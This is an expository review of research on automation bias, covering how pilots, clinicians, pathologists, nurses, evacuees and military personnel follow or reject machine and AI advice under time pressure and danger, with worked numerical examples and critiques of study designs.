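Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*. The clinicians thought AI could be useful in triage, coordination and training, but worried about privacy, legal liability, unreliable technology and losing professional autonomy. They also doubted that software would understand the context of a scene, and they didn't want another device that slowed them down.

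Hou and colleagues also describe problems with the tools crews already have. Radio channels get congested, and vehicle displays are of limited use when a scene changes quickly. Hospital and ambulance records are often incompatible, and protocol apps work poorly for unusual patients. A calmer adviser would solve none of these problems, although software that automatically sent a patient's details to the hospital might help with one.

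Crews rely on a shared understanding of what is happening, which they build by watching the patient and talking to one another. Hou and colleagues warn that a paramedic who leaves a monitor to the AI may be slower to notice a subtle change in the patient. An unexplained recommendation can also leave the team unsure what it was based on.

The Dutch trauma app addresses at least the complaint about extra work. Gulickx and colleagues plan for it to pull vital signs and the urgency of the call directly from the ambulance's digital records and update its prediction as new readings arrive. It can also make a prediction when some readings are missing, though probably a less precise one. The crew would still have to enter the injuries they suspect.

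## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

People who accept wrong advice from a machine may not have checked it, or may have seen evidence against it and followed it anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. The situation was evidently confusing even without automation, since 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, but the automated advice tripled that share.

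### How checking fails

People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, and checking a machine's answer takes effort. Skipping the check is easy because the answer is usually right and often arrives before they have finished thinking. Skitka and Mosier attribute automation bias more to this kind of shortcut than to any belief that computers have better judgment than people.

Other researchers give that belief more weight. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. The participants then learned that the aid had made twice as many mistakes as they had. Even so, explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, perhaps because the mistakes then seemed excusable.

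An aid also lets people attend to something else, which is often the reason for having it. A dispatcher who relies on software to detect a cardiac arrest can concentrate on calming the caller, which helps unless the software misses one. Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre of their model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. But divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because a later review found automation bias even among people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart tracing.

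People may check less if they feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But performance did not change significantly when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

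Fear of blame can lead people to follow a machine they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software could reliably predict a person's behaviour. They still preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, and a reminder to check the evidence would not prevent it.

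People can look at the right evidence without taking it in. Some make commission errors even after viewing all the information they need, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe their decisions, the pilots often "remembered" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. Expectation may have misled the Vincennes crew in a similar way.

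### Why a better aid can make errors harder to catch

People who use an unreliable aid see errors often, so they keep checking it. As the aid improves, they see fewer errors and may stop checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions and its users catch 80 of those errors. A better version is wrong in only 10, but its users trust it more and catch just one. Fewer errors get through overall, nine instead of 20, but the chance that any given error gets through rises from 20% to 90%.

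Making an aid more accurate can increase the number of errors its users miss. If a new aid makes a tenth as many errors as the old one over the same number of decisions, uncaught errors rise only if the share that users miss grows more than tenfold. That is possible only if they previously missed fewer than one error in ten, and the total can rise most for the most careful users, who missed the fewest. For example, a crew that caught 95 of the old aid's 100 errors, but only one of the new aid's ten, would go from five uncaught errors to nine.

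Some decline in checking is sensible. If a fraction *f* of the aid's advice is wrong, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and a check always catches an error but imposes a burden *k*, checking is worthwhile only when *f* × *L* is greater than *k*. A more reliable aid makes *f* smaller, so people can reasonably stop checking advice about minor matters. When lives are at stake, checking remains worthwhile at much lower error rates. Spending ten seconds checking each of 1,000 calls takes less than three hours in total, which is worthwhile if it catches one fatal error, unless the delays themselves cause deaths.

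### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use "weak automation bias" for following a machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. They regard this as a kind of negligence, because the person should have looked. In strong automation bias, the person has looked at the evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more authoritative than their own.

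An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues with 28 pathology experts gives an example of the strong form of automation bias. The experts estimated how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved 29 of these, but in the other 38 it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

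Neither term applies unless the person could realistically have found and understood the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to produce lists of possible targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some names. Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute a wrongful killing to misuse of the system, not to automation bias, if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check the name. Similarly, if a dispatcher follows bad advice because the employer allows no time to question an alert, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

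### The simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges for dangerous readings and pressed a button when the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but told them the other instruments were always accurate.

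The flights included 100 events that required a response. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number that students handled correctly. The figures for wrong instructions are derived from Skitka's other results.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
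| 6 where it gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it. The published paper's abstract says the opposite, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid gained students about 11 events and lost them about six. It would still do net harm if an error on one of those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an error on an ordinary one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but a study of students at a desktop computer is limited evidence for that.

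Too much trust is a poor explanation for these errors. The students with the aid rated its instructions about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. All of them remembered that the gauges and other instruments were accurate, yet on average they obeyed about four of the six wrong instructions. They may have trusted the aid more at first, since they rated it only at the end. Still, the results suggest that many acted without looking at the gauges, which would be weak automation bias.

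The students with the aid don't seem to have put any spare attention to good use, either. They followed the target no better than the students without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

### Prescriptions

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed drugs for nine written cases on a simulated computer system. Every case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software correctly warned about it in three cases, gave no warnings in another three, and in the remaining three missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check a drug reference built into the system.

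| Alerts | Cases where students missed the dangerous drug | Cases where students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without any alerts, the students still missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs, so the faulty software accounted for only about 29 percentage points of the 77.8%. It had a much larger effect on safe drugs, raising the share that students left out by about 57 points. Leaving out a drug can harm a patient who needs it, even though it may seem cautious.

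The design may exaggerate the omission errors. Both faults occurred in the same case, so a student who removed the safe drug may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. Giving each fault to a different group of students would show how much this mattered.

Lyell and colleagues also made some cases longer and interrupted others with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected automation bias. If overloaded attention were the main cause, we would expect some effect, although a single interruption is mild compared with the demands of a busy hospital ward.

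### Mammograms

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale used in breast screening. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

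| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to the loss of helpful advice, because correct suggestions probably improved the ratings in the middle column. A group with no suggestions would have shown how much harm the wrong ones did.

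Experience doesn't always protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in one of Mosier's studies, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Veterans may be better at recognising a false suggestion but less alert to a missing warning, because they have spent more years with equipment that worked.

A smaller experiment did compare readers with and without AI. Researchers tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The wrong prompts therefore seem to have affected where the readers looked as well as what they concluded, which fits the idea that an aid redirects attention.

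### Physicians with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

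Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the faulty ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups scored the same on the three cases with sound advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three with faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

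The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice, because no group worked without AI. It also doesn't show that the course was useless, since untrained physicians might have done even worse.

A language model can also produce reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which a gauge or a red light cannot. Sánchez suggests that fluent, confident wording may make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

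### Nurses judging who is in danger

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment closest to emergency work. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients remotely and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Charts showed the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

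*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the most accurate AI predictions improved performance by 53% to 67%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by 96% to 120%. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how well participants' concern distinguished emergency patients from the others. If participants without AI rated their concern for emergency patients four points higher on average, a 100% fall would remove that gap, and a 120% fall would leave them nearly one point more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

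The contrary evidence was on the screen. The notes sometimes highlighted data that did not support the prediction, but they made little difference. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the predicted probability, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". AI Frontiers reports that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that the results did not stem from laziness or a conscious choice to defer to the AI.

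That sounds more like looking at the information without taking it in than failing to look at it. It is harder to say whether this was strong automation bias, since a participant who never understood that the vital signs contradicted the prediction did not knowingly choose the prediction over them. The AI also did badly on some patients whom the nurses found easy to assess alone, so its errors led them to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right.

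### What the experiments have in common

None of these experiments shows how often wrong advice causes harm at work, because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. The aid failed on 12% of events in the flight study, 30% of the main mammograms and half of the cases for physicians in the faulty-advice group. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so people might catch even fewer of a good system's rare errors. But researchers also choose errors that suit the experiment, and those may be more convincing than the ones a system makes in real use.

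The participants had little at stake. The students in the flight study took part for course credit, and the medical students received two cinema vouchers. Someone who skips a check in those conditions might make the same check for a real patient. But staff in a real hospital are interrupted more and have less time, and those who have used a system for years may have stopped checking it.

All the participants in the flight and prescribing experiments were students, as were nearly all of those in the nursing experiment. The nursing experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it gives little basis for conclusions about experienced staff. None of these experiments was designed to frighten participants, so only other experiments, which vary deadlines and danger, can show whether stress makes people rely on machines more.

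### Bias or reasonable trust?

Following a machine against one's own judgement can be reasonable even when the machine turns out to be wrong. Suppose a dispatcher is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind and the software is right about 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. If *p* is the dispatcher's accuracy and *a* is the software's, the chance that the software is right when they disagree is

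*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)].

Here the software has a 79% chance of being right, so the dispatcher should usually defer to it. About a fifth of those decisions to defer will be wrong. Those errors count as overreliance, but they aren't evidence of bias. If the dispatcher hears the patient talking and is therefore 95% likely to be right, the software's chance falls to 32% and the dispatcher should ignore it.

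Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection to their idea of strong automation bias. The pathologists who gave up correct estimates may have been unsure of them, so deferring to the AI could have been rational. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what a system's abilities justify, however unsure the user feels. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system had too little data on people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its rejection of such an applicant. The officer ignores a specific reason to doubt that recommendation.

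The loan officer does seem biased. But Jovchevski and colleagues also propose judging whether trust was excessive by whether the resulting decisions were correct, which is less convincing when there are few decisions. Someone who sensibly follows a system that is right 90% of the time will sometimes be wrong, and an experimenter who plants extra errors can make that sensible policy look foolish.

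Reasonable trust explains some of the experiments better than others. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, and mammograms are often ambiguous, so they had some reason to defer. The flight students had less reason, because they knew the gauges were always right. Lyell and colleagues told their students to trust the drug reference over the alerts, so a student who had read it and still obeyed a false alert would have had little justification.

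Researchers could separate bias from reasonable trust by asking participants for an answer and a confidence rating before showing them any advice. Different groups would get machines that were right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, with enough practice and feedback to learn how accurate their machine was. The researchers could then calculate how often people at each level of confidence were right, and use the formula to find when they should switch to the machine's answer. Reasonable participants would often follow the 95% machine, but follow the 60% machine only when they were close to guessing. If the groups using these two machines followed them equally often, their trust would not depend on the machine's record.

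Experiments should give some groups the same advice from a supposed human colleague with the same record. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. But the supposed source mattered in a trust game cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing that person's past choices. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when an AI supposedly recommended cooperating. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect.

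The experiment would also need to record whether participants checked the evidence, both when the machine was right and when it was wrong. Researchers could vary how long a check took and how much money a mistake cost. A reasonable participant might skip a 30-second check when a mistake cost little, but would do a two-second check when a mistake cost a lot. Someone using the machine's answer as a substitute for evidence would often skip both.

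## Do time pressure and danger make people rely on the machine more?

Deadlines often make people follow a machine's wrong advice more, but they can also make people follow it less. Danger may increase reliance too, but the experiments that come closest to real danger mostly lack a calm group for comparison. Both questions matter for the fourth premise, that a stressed person can use advice well. In the earlier formula, stress could lower *r* (the share of good corrections a person accepts), raise *w* (the share of bad corrections a person accepts), or raise both.

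### Sick aliens and a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to choose medicines for a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. One medicine was best, another worked less well and the rest were wrong. An AI recommended a medicine for each alien and gave a short reason. It recommended the best one 60% of the time, the weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

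In the second and larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no AI, some saw its recommendation along with the puzzle, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. About half had a clock with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned red when the time ran out, but they could go over. The scores below give full marks for the best medicine and half marks for the weaker one.

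| AI advice | Score without clock | Score with clock | Matched faulty advice without clock | Matched faulty advice with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 points without AI but by only three with it, even though it made those who saw the recommendation first much more likely to give the AI's answer when that answer was wrong. Showing the advice with the puzzle raised scores by 23 points under time pressure and by 11 points without time pressure.

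Both results can be true because the AI was right more often than not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right on 80 of 100 decisions. Calm people who see its advice get 72 of those 80 right, along with 12 of the 20 on which the AI is wrong. People in a hurry follow the advice more often, so they get 74 of the 80 right but only 8 of the 20. Their total falls only from 84 to 82, while their errors after bad advice rise from 8 to 12. If hurrying without AI would have lowered their total by 15, the advice prevented most of that drop, but hurrying still made them more likely to be misled when the advice was wrong.

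The net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the same rates, if the AI were wrong half the time, calm people would make 75 right decisions and hurried people about 66.

The figures for faulty advice somewhat overstate the problem because they count every answer that matched the AI's, including some mistakes that people in a hurry would have made unaided. Also, half of the faulty recommendations were for the weaker medicine, and settling for a decent answer can be sensible when other patients are waiting.

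Swaroop and colleagues' other results were less clear. The rise among people who answered first could have been due to chance. Another group, which got a random mix of the three arrangements, matched faulty advice slightly less often with the clock (44%) than without it (50%). In the first experiment, each of 159 people worked both with and without the clock. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle matched faulty advice 51% of the time without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could also have been due to chance. People who had worked with the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

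### Ten seconds per image

Pathology experts showed a milder version of the same pattern in the experiment where they sometimes gave up correct assessments for an AI's wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then with the AI. Both times, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

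Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown therefore seems to have affected their error less when they had the AI, but this difference was far from statistically significant (*P* = .46).

The evidence that hurry increased reliance is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the experts' average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. This need not be a bias, because hurry made their own estimates worse, and relying more on advice makes sense when one's own judgement is less reliable. For example, if an AI is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a person about 70%, the formula in the previous section gives the AI a 63% chance of being right when they disagree. If hurry lowers the person's accuracy to 60%, that chance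 rises to 73%.

The experts gave up correct assessments equally often with and without the countdown, for 19 of 280 images in each condition. But in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more common. That may be right, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

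The countdown was also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases still waiting, not by a timer on each one.

### When hurry makes people ignore advice

Some experiments have found that people rely on automation less when time is short. Rosbach and colleagues cite one such result by Rieger and Manzey, and an earlier result by Rice and colleagues that suggested people rely on it more.

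The findings may disagree partly because studies limit time at different stages of the task. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and then decided whether to change their answer. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced it.

Under a deadline, people may simply stick with whichever answer they already have. Accepting the machine's answer is quickest when it comes first, and people who have already answered save time by keeping their own. The people in the alien experiment who answered first don't quite fit this explanation, since their reliance rose slightly, if at all, but they had a fairly generous 20 seconds to reconsider.

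The effect of time pressure on a dispatcher may depend on when an alert arrives. An alert ten seconds into a call may give the dispatcher a first idea of what is wrong. Two minutes later, the dispatcher has already formed an idea, and hurry may lead them to reject an alert that correctly contradicts it. If so, software that waits for more evidence before raising an alert could be more accurate but have less influence on a dispatcher in a hurry.

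### Smoke in the corridor

Experiments on danger have to simulate it to keep participants safe. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room, where they read an article. Smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly on the way to the room.

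Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports on 42 volunteers, most of them students, and includes some harder tests. An experimenter told several people that the robot had broken down. For others, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency, and some people still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the other 16 must have too.

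The 26 may not have been making a mistake. The smoke was in the corridor they had used to enter, and a good guide might lead people away from it. The robot also had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so a visitor could reasonably suppose it had information about the fire. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance, but far fewer people faced that choice.

All participants encountered the smoke and the alarm, so the experiment cannot show that danger increased their reliance. The Georgia Tech Research Institute offers a rough comparison with earlier simulations, in which there was no realistic emergency and people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Danger might explain the difference, but so might the presence of a real robot.

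### Towards the fire

A larger experiment at the University of California, Merced, had a robot lead people towards danger. According to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, nearly three in five participants followed it, even after watching it get lost and admit its mistakes.

A South Korean news story by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, describes the experiment in more detail. About 300 students entered a detailed virtual copy of a real laboratory. Their robot guide took two wrong turns and acknowledged them. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, participants heard recorded screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it, and 59% went past a safe exit or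 hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

When the robot lost power and stopped guiding them, every participant fled to safety or hid. It is therefore unlikely that they had followed it because they were too panicked to move or unable to find a safe place.

The robot's appearance made a large difference, with 69% following a humanoid robot and 49% following one that did not look human. Students who already liked robots were also more likely to follow. The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows attention and strengthens the urge to stay close to others, which becomes dangerous when someone treats a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

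That explanation fits the effect of appearance, but the people with each kind of robot faced the same emergencies. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of a human shape during a crisis, but not whether the crisis made people more willing to follow. Danger may even have made them less willing. Participants presumably followed both wrong turns while they were calm, although they had little reason to refuse then.

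### Deciding whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use advice about simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, some marked with an enemy symbol and others with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and decided whether to launch a missile.

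To make the stakes feel real, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike can cause. The robot also warned them that it could be wrong.

| Result | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

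When the robot agreed with them, participants almost never changed their answer. When it disagreed, they were more likely to give in if they had been unsure, and somewhat more likely if they had been wrong. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so bad advice to hold fire had more influence than bad advice to strike.

Participants had little evidence that the robot's advice was worthless, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have been expected to ignore a robot that disagreed with them half of the time. They never learned who had been right, and there were only 12 rounds. If their mistakes were independent of the robot's, someone who was right 72% of the time could expect to agree with a robot that was right 90% of the time on about eight of the 12 rounds. The random robot agreed with participants on six, and few people would notice that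 difference.

Deferring also made sense given what participants believed. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, but they had almost no evidence that the robot was that capable.

These results concern uncertainty more than stress. Participants had unlimited time to decide, and no version of the task had trivial stakes to compare with the drone strikes. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not "particularly stressful".

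### Other reasons to follow

Volunteers tend to do what researchers ask, so someone told by a researcher to follow a robot to a meeting room may assume the instruction still applies when the alarm sounds. Obedience and trust explain equally well what the Merced students did after the robot lost power, because they no longer had an instruction to obey. But obedience doesn't easily explain why the humanoid robot attracted so many more followers, since people with either robot were in the same experiment.

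Holbrook and colleagues argue that their participants trusted the robot's competence and were not merely conforming, because those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. However, participants rated the robot after the task, so those who had changed several answers on its advice had a motive to see it as intelligent.

Participants may also have felt safe. A person who thinks of an evacuation as a game may follow the guide because games usually work that way, and might act differently if the smoke were real. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) note in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that a true fight-or-flight response depends on believing that the danger is real. They used virtual reality partly because physical evacuations are difficult and costly to stage.

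Some evidence suggests that virtual evacuations are a fair substitute for physical ones. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual copy of an earlier physical experiment. People in the two settings chose similar exits, took about as long to get out and trusted the robot to a similar degree. But neither setting had a real fire, so the match is better evidence that virtual reality can replace a drill than that a drill can predict behaviour in a disaster.

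Reasonable deference explains some of these results better than others. Robinette's volunteers may not have known the building, and there was smoke where they had come in. The Merced students, however, had watched their robot guide go wrong twice and could see or hear the danger ahead. A few might have thought the robot knew a way round the fire, but it is hard to believe that 59% had good reason to think so.

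People follow one another in danger too. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* describes a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke entered a room where people were waiting. The smoke was reported by 75% of those who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Following a robot may be part of the same tendency to take cues from others when it is unclear what to do. Researchers could test whether people follow machines more readily than they follow other people by seeing how many would follow a human guide who had just taken two wrong turns.

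### What the experiments varied

Only the experiments with deadlines compared people under more and less stress:

| Experiment | Source of stress | Comparison with less stress | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60-second clock | Yes | Adults online |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown | Yes | Pathology experts |
| Robinette and colleagues | Smoke and an alarm | No | Mostly students |
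| Merced evacuation | Virtual fire or shooting | None reported | Students |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Imagined civilian deaths | No | Students and adults online |

Researchers could separate the effect of fear from that of time pressure by giving the same advice to four groups: calm people with plenty of time, calm people with a deadline, frightened people with plenty of time and frightened people with a deadline. Each group would need both good and bad advice, because greater reliance isn't always harmful. In the earlier example with 1,000 decisions, the number of right decisions was 800 + 100*r* − 50*w*. If fear made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, raising *r* and *w* by 0.2 each, they would make ten more right decisions. Fear would make the advice less useful only if *w* rose by more than twice as much as *r*.

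The robot evacuations cannot answer this question, because the Merced robot led people towards danger. The experiment measured how many people would follow bad guidance, but not how many would accept good guidance they would otherwise have rejected. A frightened person who follows every instruction may be better off if the guide is nearly always right, but much worse off if it is wrong about the building.

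None of these experiments focused on dispatchers, paramedics, firefighters or police officers. The pathology experts were the only group chosen for professional skill, and their task had no immediate life-or-death consequences. Those with more years of experience relied on the AI less, so trained responders may be harder to mislead than students. But responders who have learned to resist bad advice may also resist good advice.

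Holbrook and colleagues call for experiments with military, police and emergency medical personnel in settings realistic enough to engage their emotions. Some research is moving in that direction. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI* (2026) reports that the psychologist Hansol Rheem is studying how virtual reality and robotic teammates could help prepare responders to assess victims after an earthquake or transport accident.

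## Does AI advice improve decisions on balance?

On average, people make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but worse ones than the person or the AI, whichever is better, would make alone. Whether an emergency service would benefit depends on how accurate its AI is and how often people follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. People also reject advice that would have helped them, so overreliance is only part of the problem. Much of the evidence that people reject good advice comes from soldiers and ambulance dispatchers, whom most of the experiments on overreliance did not include.

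### Soldiers who preferred a human source

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of an AI system that helps armed forces choose targets, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel as participants. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. Giving participants more detailed information closed this gap.

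This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the officers' response depended on the source of the advice. It is harder to say that the officers were wrong, because a decision about a strike that would kill civilians has no established correct answer, and an officer who refuses the strike may be making the better decision.

The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky contrasts this with a common assumption among legal scholars that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. People who prefer human sources may also still rely too much on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers approve 80% of the strikes a colleague recommends and 70% of those the AI recommends, when a careful look at the evidence would support only half. They would accept the AI's advice less often than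 a colleague's, but still too often.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a task with right answers. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier.

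In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. About half of those rounds had correct advice, so the risk when the advice was wrong was roughly twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after statistical adjustment. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjustment accounted for this, but it cannot establish whether military training caused the remaining difference.

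Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make this error far more common than following wrong advice. Those figures are almost certainly too high. They appear to include every round in which the advice was correct and the participant kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right. The cadets' 229 rejections would make up nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, but cadets were right 77% of the time, so in most of those rounds they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

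The cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, so they showed little sign of algorithm aversion in the strict sense. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which seems sensible.

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a real case of rejected machine advice, and write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The Navy's investigation only partly supports this account. The crew misread the aircraft's altitude, which the system had reported correctly, but they relied on the misleading transponder code it reported.

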